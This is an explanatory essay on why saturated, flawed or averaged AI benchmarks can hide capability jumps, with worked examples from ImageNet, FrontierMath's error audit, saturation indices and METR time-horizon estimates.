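# How saturated and averaged benchmarks can hide jumps in AI capability

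## What a capability jump is and how a benchmark could show it

Researchers, companies and governments follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Analysts can plot the best score to date against the models' release dates. The slope of that curve can understate or overstate the speed of progress, though many readers treat the two as the same. A new model can be far more capable than the last one but score about the same, or it can score much higher although little in the model has changed.

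### How people build and score a benchmark

For years most benchmarks shared a design that Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, describes as text-only, easy to grade, quick to work through, and set in fields where human experts still outperformed AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is typical. Epoch AI's public hub of results opened with two such tests, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond is a harder subset of GPQA with multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and biology, and MATH Level 5 consists of the hardest questions from a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI now considers this design obsolete and GPQA saturated, meaning that GPQA scores no longer reliably separate the best models.

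The simplest scoring rule counts the share of right answers. The essay *General capability* notes that under this rule, guessing alone earns 20% on questions with five options, and faulty questions can keep the highest reachable score below 100%.

Other scoring rules leave more to the designer. From 2010 the ImageNet challenge had programs label photographs and, in later years, draw boxes around the objects in them. The organisers had to decide when a box was good enough, as Olga Russakovsky and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). An older contest required the overlap between the drawn box and the true one to be at least half of the area they cover together. Under that rule, a box 20 pixels square drawn around an object 10 pixels square fails because the overlap is only 100/400, or 0.25, even though the box is off by no more than the average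 human annotator's. The organisers therefore loosened the threshold for small objects, so the same program could get a different score. The change affected 5.5% of the objects in one of their data sets.

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model may solve an item on one attempt and miss it on the next. Benchmarks commonly report pass@1, the share of items a model solves when it tries each once. If the model's chance of solving item *i* is *p<sub>i</sub>*, its expected pass@1 is the average of the *p<sub>i</sub>*. Very different models can have the same average. A model that always solves the same 30 items out of 100 and no others scores 30%, and a model with a 30% chance on every item also scores 30% on average. Given ten independent tries at each item, the first model still solves 30 items, while the second solves about 97.

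### Why a score is a lower bound

A score records what a model did under one set-up. A different prompt, better tools or more computing power might have raised it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers give models "scaffolding", software that lets them plan, remember and use tools such as a web browser. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use. If *S*(*m*, *c*) is the score of model *m* under set-up *c*, the model's ability on that benchmark is the highest *S* that any set-up would reach. Testers try only a few set-ups, so the best score they record may be lower than the model's ability.

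Nobody knows how far the true figure lies above the measured one. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI could accomplish any task if it thought for long enough. In experiments, scores tend to rise at best logarithmically with thinking time, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the computing required. The article also points out that tests before release cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do if the model improves through repeated attempts at a task.

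The lower bound holds only if the model was not trained on the test questions and did not exploit a loophole in the grading, since either can raise its score above its ability. The bound also applies to ability on items like those in the test, not to usefulness at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests than in practice.

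A comparison of two models is also a comparison of their set-ups, so part of an apparent jump may come from better scaffolding. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's combined index of many tests, notes that the results it takes from outside sources generally do not use the same scaffold for different models. Using the same set-up for both models removes this problem but can create another, because a budget that was ample for last year's model may cut the new one off before it finishes.

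### Measuring a jump in time

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at its date. A capability jump is a gain between successive frontier models that is much larger than the earlier trend predicts. One useful measure of a jump's size is how many years early the gain came. The research group AI Impacts used this measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked for abrupt advances in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other fields to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly too.

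AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If *G* is the gain since the last data point, *r* is the earlier rate of progress per year and *t* is the number of years since that point, the gain equals *G*/*r* years of earlier progress and the discontinuity is *G*/*r* − *t* years. In AI Impacts' example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

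AI models follow one another quickly, so months are the more convenient unit. Suppose the best score on an index has been rising by one point a month, and a new model comes out four months after the last frontier model and scores ten points higher. That gain equals ten months of progress at the previous rate but took only four, so the model is six months ahead of the trend.

Choosing *r* takes the most judgement. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly show something else, and it wants at least two earlier points. It keeps using the old trend after one leap, and accepts that a faster period has begun only after two in a row. A researcher then decides whether the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, AI Impacts calls the discontinuity "robust". The choice of trend can affect the result more than anything else. The steamship *Great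 Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it around 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially. But warships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and by that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found ten events that produced a robust discontinuity, worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Its cut-offs of ten and a hundred years are also far too coarse for present-day AI. The study also found that fifteen of the trends changed their growth rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace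 calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability is a warning of faster progress to come, which is a good reason to notice it early.

### The missing unit

ImageNet supplies a real case. The best program mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, brought the figure down to 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the leap on three scales, and the contest's published error rates are enough to redo the sums:

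| Scale | Gain 2010–11 | Gain 2011–12 | Years of prior progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Base-2 logarithm of the error rate | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Every row uses the same programs and images, yet the last answer is about twice the first. AI Impacts finds the raw error rate the least plausible of the three scales, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. It does not choose between the other two. The earlier trend is also based on only two contests.

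On an interval scale, such as a thermometer's, equal steps mean equal amounts. A benchmark score is an interval scale for the number of items solved, but people rarely care about that number for its own sake. They care about an ability, such as mathematical ability, and the score is an unknown function of it. If that function always rises, the better model still gets the higher score, but equal gaps in score may not mean equal gaps in ability.

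Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that benchmark scales are uneven because most tests are mixed collections of tasks, and the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, had 300 problems in its original three tiers, so a 20-point gain means 60 newly solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that all 60 required. A ten-point gain may therefore represent different amounts of progress on different tests, or at different points on the same test's scale. Lizka would use such scores to rank models and mark milestones, but not to judge how fast AI is improving. Lizka has fewer concerns about quantities with a natural unit, such as the profit an AI agent earns.

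*General capability* goes further and doubts that AI capability as a whole has any proper unit. A sprinter twice as fast as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but nobody can say what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would do. The essay takes an example from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose statistical model put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had felt it was smaller. The paper suggested that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the step feel smaller, or that data on the early models were too sparse. The essay argues that the sizes of the steps result from the modelling assumptions, so they should not be expected to match people's sense of progress.

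Epoch AI nevertheless considers growth trends in its index "very useful" for detecting whether progress has sped up, while granting that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if index points translated into real-world impact. This view is defensible because measuring a jump in months of prior progress divides one gain by another on the same scale. Doubling every score doubles both *G* and *r*, so the result stays the same. Warping, where the scale stretches in one region and shrinks in another, can still change the result. The three estimates for AlexNet show how much that can matter, but all of them put it years ahead of the trend. Calling its gain ordinary would require arguing that the fall from 28.2% to 25.8% was as big an advance as the fall from 25.8% to 16.4%.

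Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of scale. If one group of developers reaches in October the score that another reached in January, the lag is nine months on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. Lizka accepts such comparisons but notes that catching up means little once all the models score near the maximum. Lizka also finds an acceleration more believable when scores on several narrow tests jump at once, but warns that benchmarks are not very independent, so twenty of them moving together may count as only about three data points.

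The critics are right that the exact size of a jump means little unless whoever reports it states the scale and the stretch of trend used to measure it. But a departure from the trend that appears on every reasonable scale is still evidence that something changed.

### Three ways to be wrong about a jump

A real jump can go unseen. The new model is well ahead of the trend in ability, and the published scores stay on it.

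A metric can also show a jump when the underlying progress is gradual, and some researchers hold that many reported leaps in language models are of this kind. Grace describes a clear historical case. In 1919 a modified bomber made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, at about four times the average speed of the fastest liner. The speed and range of aeroplanes had been growing since 1903, but none of this growth affected the record for crossing the ocean until their range reached some 1,600 miles. The record then jumped in one day, which was a real change for anyone who wanted to cross the Atlantic but did not reflect a sudden improvement in aircraft.

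Finally, observers may recognise a real jump only some time after it happens. If AI Impacts researchers know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015 for lack of better information. Jumps in AI are also recorded late when testers run a benchmark rarely, or when a company uses a model internally for months before outsiders can examine it. The chart may then show the jump at full size but at too late a date, and the people who needed the warning won't have had it in time.

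Benchmarks can miss a capability jump for three main reasons. Every test has a lowest and a highest possible score, and near either one, a large gain in ability barely changes the result. Averaging over many tests dilutes a large gain on a few of them. A gain in an ability that no test item requires doesn't change any score.

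## How a test near its maximum score compresses a jump

When the best model answers 95% of a test correctly, the next one can gain at most five points. Earlier models may have gained twenty points at a time, so a five-point gain looks like a slowdown even if the new model is far more capable. The compression gets worse as the best score approaches the ceiling, the highest score that can be reached.

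### Deriving the compression

Specialists in testing often describe the link between ability and score with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a maximum:

score = *u* / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

Here *u* is the ceiling. The difficulty is the level of ability at which a model scores half of *u*, and *a* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. Differentiating the formula gives the slope, the gain in score per small gain in ability:

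slope = *a* × score × (*u* − score) / *u*

The last part, (*u* − score)/*u*, is the headroom, the share of the reachable score that the model has yet to gain. The slope is greatest when the score is half of *u*, where it equals *au*/4. Closer to the ceiling, the score hardly changes while the headroom shrinks towards zero, so the slope does too.

In this example, *a* is 1, the ceiling is 100%, and ability is measured in logits. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so a gain of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. A model that solves half the items has odds of 1 to 1, and one more logit raises them to 2.72 to 1, or a score of 73.1%. A model at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and one more logit raises them to about 52 to 1, or 98.1%. The same gain in ability adds 23.1 points in the middle of the scale but only 3.1 near the top.

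Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, which flattens the overall curve, and a few very hard items can leave some room for improvement for longer. But whether or not the curve is logistic, the score can rise by at most *u* minus the current score.

### How small gains get lost in the noise

A three-point gain would still be easy to see if scores were exact. But a benchmark is only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures this chance variation. For two models with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> on *n* independent items, the standard error of the difference is

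√((*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*)

The table shows the result of a one-logit gain for tests of two lengths, with and without a lowered ceiling. The figures in brackets give the gain in standard errors. By convention, analysts take a difference seriously once it exceeds about two standard errors.

| Ceiling | Items | Starting at half the ceiling | Starting at 95% of the ceiling |
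|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 50.0% to 73.1% (6.9) | 95.0% to 98.1% (2.4) |
| 100% | 200 | 50.0% to 73.1% (4.9) | 95.0% to 98.1% (1.7) |
| 92% | 400 | 46.0% to 67.3% (6.2) | 87.4% to 90.3% (1.3) |
| 92% | 200 | 46.0% to 67.3% (4.4) | 87.4% to 90.3% (0.9) |

The noise also shrinks as scores approach 100%, but more slowly than the gain. Cutting the headroom to a quarter cuts the gain to about a quarter but the noise only to about half. The test would need about 3,300 items instead of 400 for the gain from 95% to stand out as clearly as the gain from 50%.

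A ceiling of 92% means 8% of the items, or 32 out of 400, cannot be answered correctly. Both models fail the same 32, so these items add nothing to the comparison, but the standard formula still treats them as a source of noise. An analyst who knew which items these were could compare the models on the other 368, which would raise the gain from 1.3 standard errors to 2.3.

Converting scores to logits undoes the compression, but only if the ceiling is right. A rise from 87.4% to 90.3% is one logit if the ceiling is 92%. An analyst who assumes a ceiling of 100% gets 0.29 logits, less than a third of the true gain.

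### A jump that looks like a slowdown

The compression also distorts estimates of a jump's size, measured in months of prior progress. Suppose ability has been rising by 0.2 logits a month, and over the last five months the best score has gone from 87.5% to 95%, or 1.5 points a month. Five months later, a new model is three logits better. That is fifteen months of progress in five, so the model is ten months ahead of the trend.

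Its score is 99.7%, a gain of 4.7 points. At the earlier rate, that equals just over three months of progress, so progress appears to slow on a chart of scores. Even a perfect score would have counted as only 3.3 months.

A careful analyst would allow for the curve flattening. A model exactly on trend would have scored 98.1%, with about eight wrong answers out of 400. The model ten months ahead of the trend gets about one wrong. The jump is then a difference of only six or seven questions, which a few grading mistakes or a slightly different prompt could hide.

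### Faulty items lower the ceiling

An item may be impossible to get right because the question contains a mistake, the recorded answer is wrong, or the grading program rejects correct answers. If a share *f* of the items has such flaws, the ceiling is about 1 − *f*. A model can sometimes score slightly higher by guessing what the question's author meant or making the same mistake as the answer key. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that flawed items can make further gains either impossible or random, so a benchmark can be saturated well below 100%.

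FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, had a much lower ceiling than its makers had thought. It had 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults in Tier 4 that were discovered in January 2026. One was that the grader had rejected correct answers from five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models. The other was an error in a problem statement, and when Epoch AI fixed it and reran the stronger models, only two solved the problem. Tier 4 scores were based on 48 unpublished problems, so each problem was worth about two points.

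After a wider audit, Epoch AI released a new version on June 12, 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI repaired 123 problems and dropped 5 in Tiers 1–3, and repaired 12 and dropped 7 in Tier 4, leaving 338 of the original 350. If no model could earn credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was 57% on Tiers 1–3, where 172 of 300 problems were sound, and 62% on Tier 4, where 31 of 50 were.

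FrontierMath had more errors than expected. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) cited an original estimate of 7% and used 10% to be cautious. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consulting firm, early human reviews had flagged about one problem in twenty, and a later AI-assisted audit found the rest.

In hindsight, the 2025 article contains signs of the low ceiling. The article ran GPT-5 up to 32 times on the 290 unpublished problems of Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but the gain from each doubling of the number of runs shrank, from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. The article then gave GPT-5 a hundred more tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Across all the runs that Epoch AI had on file, models had solved 165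 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

If faults were spread evenly, about 166 of those 290 problems were sound. The near-match with 165 is partly luck, since models may have earned credit on some faulty problems and failed some sound ones. Still, the article had counted about 20% of the problems as too hard for the models of the time, on top of the 10% it allowed for errors, and the audit suggests that many of that 20% were broken. Repeated runs cannot distinguish a problem that is too hard from one that has no acceptable answer, so someone has to check the problem itself.

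The hidden ceiling also changes the meaning of scores from the months before the audit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 50% on Tiers 1–3 for GPT-5.4 Pro. With a ceiling of 57%, that was almost nine-tenths of the available score and left the next model little room to improve, even though 50% looked like the middle of the scale, where a test is most sensitive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 47.6% for GPT-5.4 and 51.7% for GPT-5.5. That step is 0.16 logits with a ceiling of 100% and about four times as much, 0.63 logits, with a ceiling of 57%. The gain is only one standard error, so neither figure is a good measure of the difference between the two models.

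After the correction, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported similar rankings and higher scores for all models. GPT-5.5 rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, according to figures Digital Applied compiled from several sources. A ceiling of 62% would explain most of that rise, and chance could account for the rest on so few problems. Faulty items had lowered the strong models' scores by roughly the same proportion, so their ranking changed little. The errors therefore did little to obscure which model was best, but they badly compressed the gaps between models and the rate at which the best score was rising.

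Scores on the corrected test are also nearing the maximum. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, the leading model in June 2026, at 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The new Tier 4 has only 41 unpublished problems, so a score of 88% leaves five unsolved.

### Items with no solution

Some items are unsolvable even though they were written correctly. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 real software vulnerabilities, and a model must use each one to run code of its choice on the target system. Its designers did not limit it to vulnerabilities known to allow this. They told Epoch AI privately that they think 60–70% do, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a full score when it combines ExploitGym with other tests. Epoch AI found that the exact ceiling barely affected its results as long as it was at least 50%.

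Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more as scores rise. A model that exploits half of the 898 vulnerabilities has solved 71% of the solvable ones if the ceiling is 70%, or 83% if the ceiling is 60%, a difference of 0.7 logits. For a model that exploits 58%, the figures are 83% and 97%, a difference of 1.8 logits, which is larger than many real differences between models.

CyberGym, an older test in which models must trigger crashes from descriptions of 1,507 known flaws, has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague, so it set the ceiling at 95%. It suspects the true ceiling is even lower, because the prompt does not make clear that only a crash from the described flaw counts.

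### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks. They chose benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major AI developers between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others that were widely cited or filled gaps in the sample. They compared the benchmarks on 14 properties, such as age, size and answer format. The sample leans towards popular tests, which readers of AI announcements are most likely to see.

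They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and better models may still raise the top scores. The definition does not depend on whether models match human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

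The team measured saturation with an index built from public leaderboards:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, from *s*<sub>1</sub> down to *s*<sub>5</sub>.
2. Estimate the standard error of *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub> with the usual formula, but divide by √*n* instead of *n*, the number of items.
3. Divide *s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub> by that standard error to get *R*.
4. Compute the index as exp(−*R*²).

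The index is 1 if the top five scores are tied and close to 0 if their spread is much larger than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. They use √*n* because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the usual formula would make the largest seem to have almost no noise.

This choice has a large effect. For example, if the best model scores 98.1% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 95%, treating the test as if it had only 20 items, as the index does, gives an *R* of 0.54 and an index of 0.75, which counts as highly saturated. The ordinary formula gives an *R* of 2.4 and an index of 0.003, at the opposite end of the scale. When the team switched to the ordinary formula, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed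 in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

By the team's main measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Some of these may still have room to show a jump. The index uses the highest observed score in place of the true ceiling, so five models bunched at 30% would also produce a high value. If the items on such a test are sound, a much better model could still jump to 60%. In a presentation of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Models clustered below the ceiling on its first version, and a later breakthrough moved the scores. A reader can't tell from a leaderboard alone whether a cluster is like this one or like the one on FrontierMath, where a hidden ceiling was holding the scores down.

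Saturation was more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than 60 months old and 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the team modelled all the properties together, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Part of the effect of size comes from the formula, which gives larger tests a lower index for the same spread of scores. The figure for newer benchmarks is more worrying for anyone trying to detect a jump, because a new test may be of little use within two years.

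Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. The groups differed in age overall, so Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert design may help. Multilingual tests also looked more durable than English-only ones until the team accounted for the multilingual tests being 16 months younger on average.

The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with hidden questions and tests with public ones. The presentation lists private test sets among the "myths" about preventing saturation, but the data can't support that claim because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time. Still, there is reason not to expect much from hiding questions, because it keeps models from training on them but doesn't make them harder or repair faulty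 ones.

The evidence on open-ended answers is stronger. The 31 benchmarks that require written answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice, and the two groups were similar in age. Removing the answer options makes guessing harder, but a model that knows the answers will score near the maximum in either format.

Akhtar and colleagues also found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong labels, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. These benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, so the study does not show whether the flaws caused the saturation. Not all of the flaws lower the highest achievable score, and overlap with training data tends to raise scores. But because two-thirds of the sample had problems, an analyst has little reason to assume that 100% is achievable on an unaudited test.

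### When a full score means the task is solved

Akhtar and colleagues stress that if a benchmark is valid and tests a clearly defined ability, models that all score near its maximum may have mastered the task. If so, the flat scores don't hide a jump in that ability, because there is no more of it to gain.

This is right for a narrow task whose questions cover the full range of difficulty, if the remaining wrong answers come from faulty questions. But most disputes about AI progress concern broader abilities, such as mathematics or programming, and a benchmark for these contains only a selection of problems up to some level of difficulty. A perfect score shows that models have mastered problems of that level. A new model may be able to solve much harder ones, but its score cannot go any higher.

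Reliability can also keep improving after a model nears a test's maximum score, and that improvement can decide whether people can use the model unsupervised. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of 2.3 logits, but only about four fewer mistakes on a 400-item test. In a job with 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one at 99.9% finishes it 90% of the time.

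Scores can also level off for reasons other than mastery. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, which found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation most dangerous on a benchmark with known flaws, because people may conclude that it has settled what models can do. They are thinking of regulators who write fixed lists of benchmarks into their procedures and can't replace the benchmarks as quickly as they stop being useful.

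As a rough rule, a test can no longer reveal any jump once even a perfect model would lead the current best by less than two standard errors. If the test has *n* sound items and the best model solves a share *h* of them, a perfect model would lead by √(*n*(1 − *h*)/*h*) standard errors, which falls below two once *h* exceeds *n*/(*n* + 4). That threshold is 99.0% for 400 sound items, 98.0% for 200, and 91% for the 41 unpublished problems in FrontierMath's new Tier 4, not far above Fable 5's score. A test stops being useful for spotting jumps some way below this threshold, because ordinary progress also takes up part of the remaining room.

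Once a test is near its maximum score, evidence of a jump has to come from harder problems or a different kind of measurement. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that near-saturated tests had made Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview look similar to GPT-5.5, while newer ones such as ExploitGym showed a wide gap. In mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. The best of the five AI systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved two (3%). A test this hard leaves plenty of room for higher scores, but it can also fail to separate models, because those that cannot solve any of the problems all score zero.

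## Time horizons and the limit set by the longest task

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Unlike percentage scores, which are compressed near 100%, time horizons have no fixed maximum. In practice, though, the length of METR's tasks limits what it can measure. For most of 2026, its suite had few tasks longer than a working day and none over 30 hours.

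### How METR computes a horizon

That suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of tasks without valid timings at 29%. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate.
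2. The AI model tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. It reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

For a task of length *t*, the curve is

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Each model has its own fitted *h* and *β*. The predicted success rate is 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

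A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from contractors new to the material, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not an experienced employee.

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These figures imply a shallow slope, with a *β* of about 0.59. Doubling the length of a task lowers the model's log-odds of success by only 0.41, so its predicted success rate falls from 81% at one hour to 66% at four hours, and is still 37% at 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks.

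### Why the uncertainty is mostly upward

The formula sets no upper limit on *h*. If a model passed every task, the best-fitting *h* would be infinite, which is no more informative than a score of 100%. The estimates become imprecise well before a model reaches that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, around an estimate of about 12 hours.

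To get this interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. In some samples, the model failed most of the long tasks. This lowers *h*, but only by a limited amount, because the model passed most of the many shorter tasks. In other samples, the model passed most of the long tasks. The curve has then hardly fallen at the 30-hour mark, and METR has to extend it past the longest task to find where it crosses 50%, which may be at 60 hours or more.

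An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, exceeded the usable range of METR's tasks. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so METR gives no precise figures above that length.

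If a time horizon doubles every *D* months, a rise from *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>2</sub> equals *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>2</sub>/*h*<sub>1</sub>) months of progress at that rate. If *D* is four months, a rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 16 hours is less than two months of progress, while a rise to 55 hours would be almost nine. METR published its figure for Opus 4.6 only in February, so Mythos Preview could have been roughly on trend or more than half a year ahead.

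The table shows how a doubling, quadrupling or eightfold increase in the true horizon would appear on the suite's longest tasks. The estimates use Opus 4.6's slope and assumed typical lengths of 11 hours for the 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours and 20 hours for the five longer ones. The last column treats each task as a single pass or fail.

| True 50% horizon | Success on 8–16-hour tasks | Success on longer tasks | Expected passes out of 31 | Gain over the 12-hour model, in standard errors |
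|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 51% | 42% | 15.5 | – |
| 24 hours | 61% | 53% | 18.6 | 0.8 |
| 48 hours | 71% | 63% | 21.5 | 1.6 |
| 96 hours | 78% | 72% | 24.0 | 2.3 |

A doubling adds about three passes, a change that chance could easily produce or cancel. Only the eightfold increase, which takes a year at four months per doubling, raises the number of passes by more than two standard errors. Running each task more often would help little, because a model tends to pass or fail a given task every time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs gave the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

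The table is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out the shorter tasks, on which a better model also gains a little, and doesn't account for models' tendency to fail the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them more precise than the separate intervals suggest. According to The Decoder, METR thinks the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but that results in this range are too uncertain for precise comparisons or extrapolation. That seems right. The suite could still have revealed a very large jump in 2026, but it could not have distinguished a jump of six months from one of eighteen.

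### How much depends on the curve

When a model's time horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. Alexander Barry examined this for METR in a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. METR had just corrected a mistake in its fitting program that had penalised steep curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

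The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. Fitting these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

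Barry then tried about ten other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. METR keeps about 85% of the suite private. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop comes from excluding a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on those few tasks than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate.

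Whether Opus 4.6 counts as a jump depends on these few tasks. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came out two and a half months earlier with a horizon of about five hours. At four months per doubling, going from 5 hours to 12 takes five months, which puts Opus 4.6 two and a half months ahead of trend. Going to 7 hours 11 minutes takes two months, which puts it slightly behind.

*How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, had made the same complaint about METR's older suite. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most at the time, so passing one or two more noticeably raised a model's horizon. METR (2026) responded in part by increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

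Errors in the human completion times add more uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of many of the tasks recorded as longest, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though Barry can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

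Other corrections go the opposite way. METR ignores failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence for the long-run trend than for a jump above it by the newest model.

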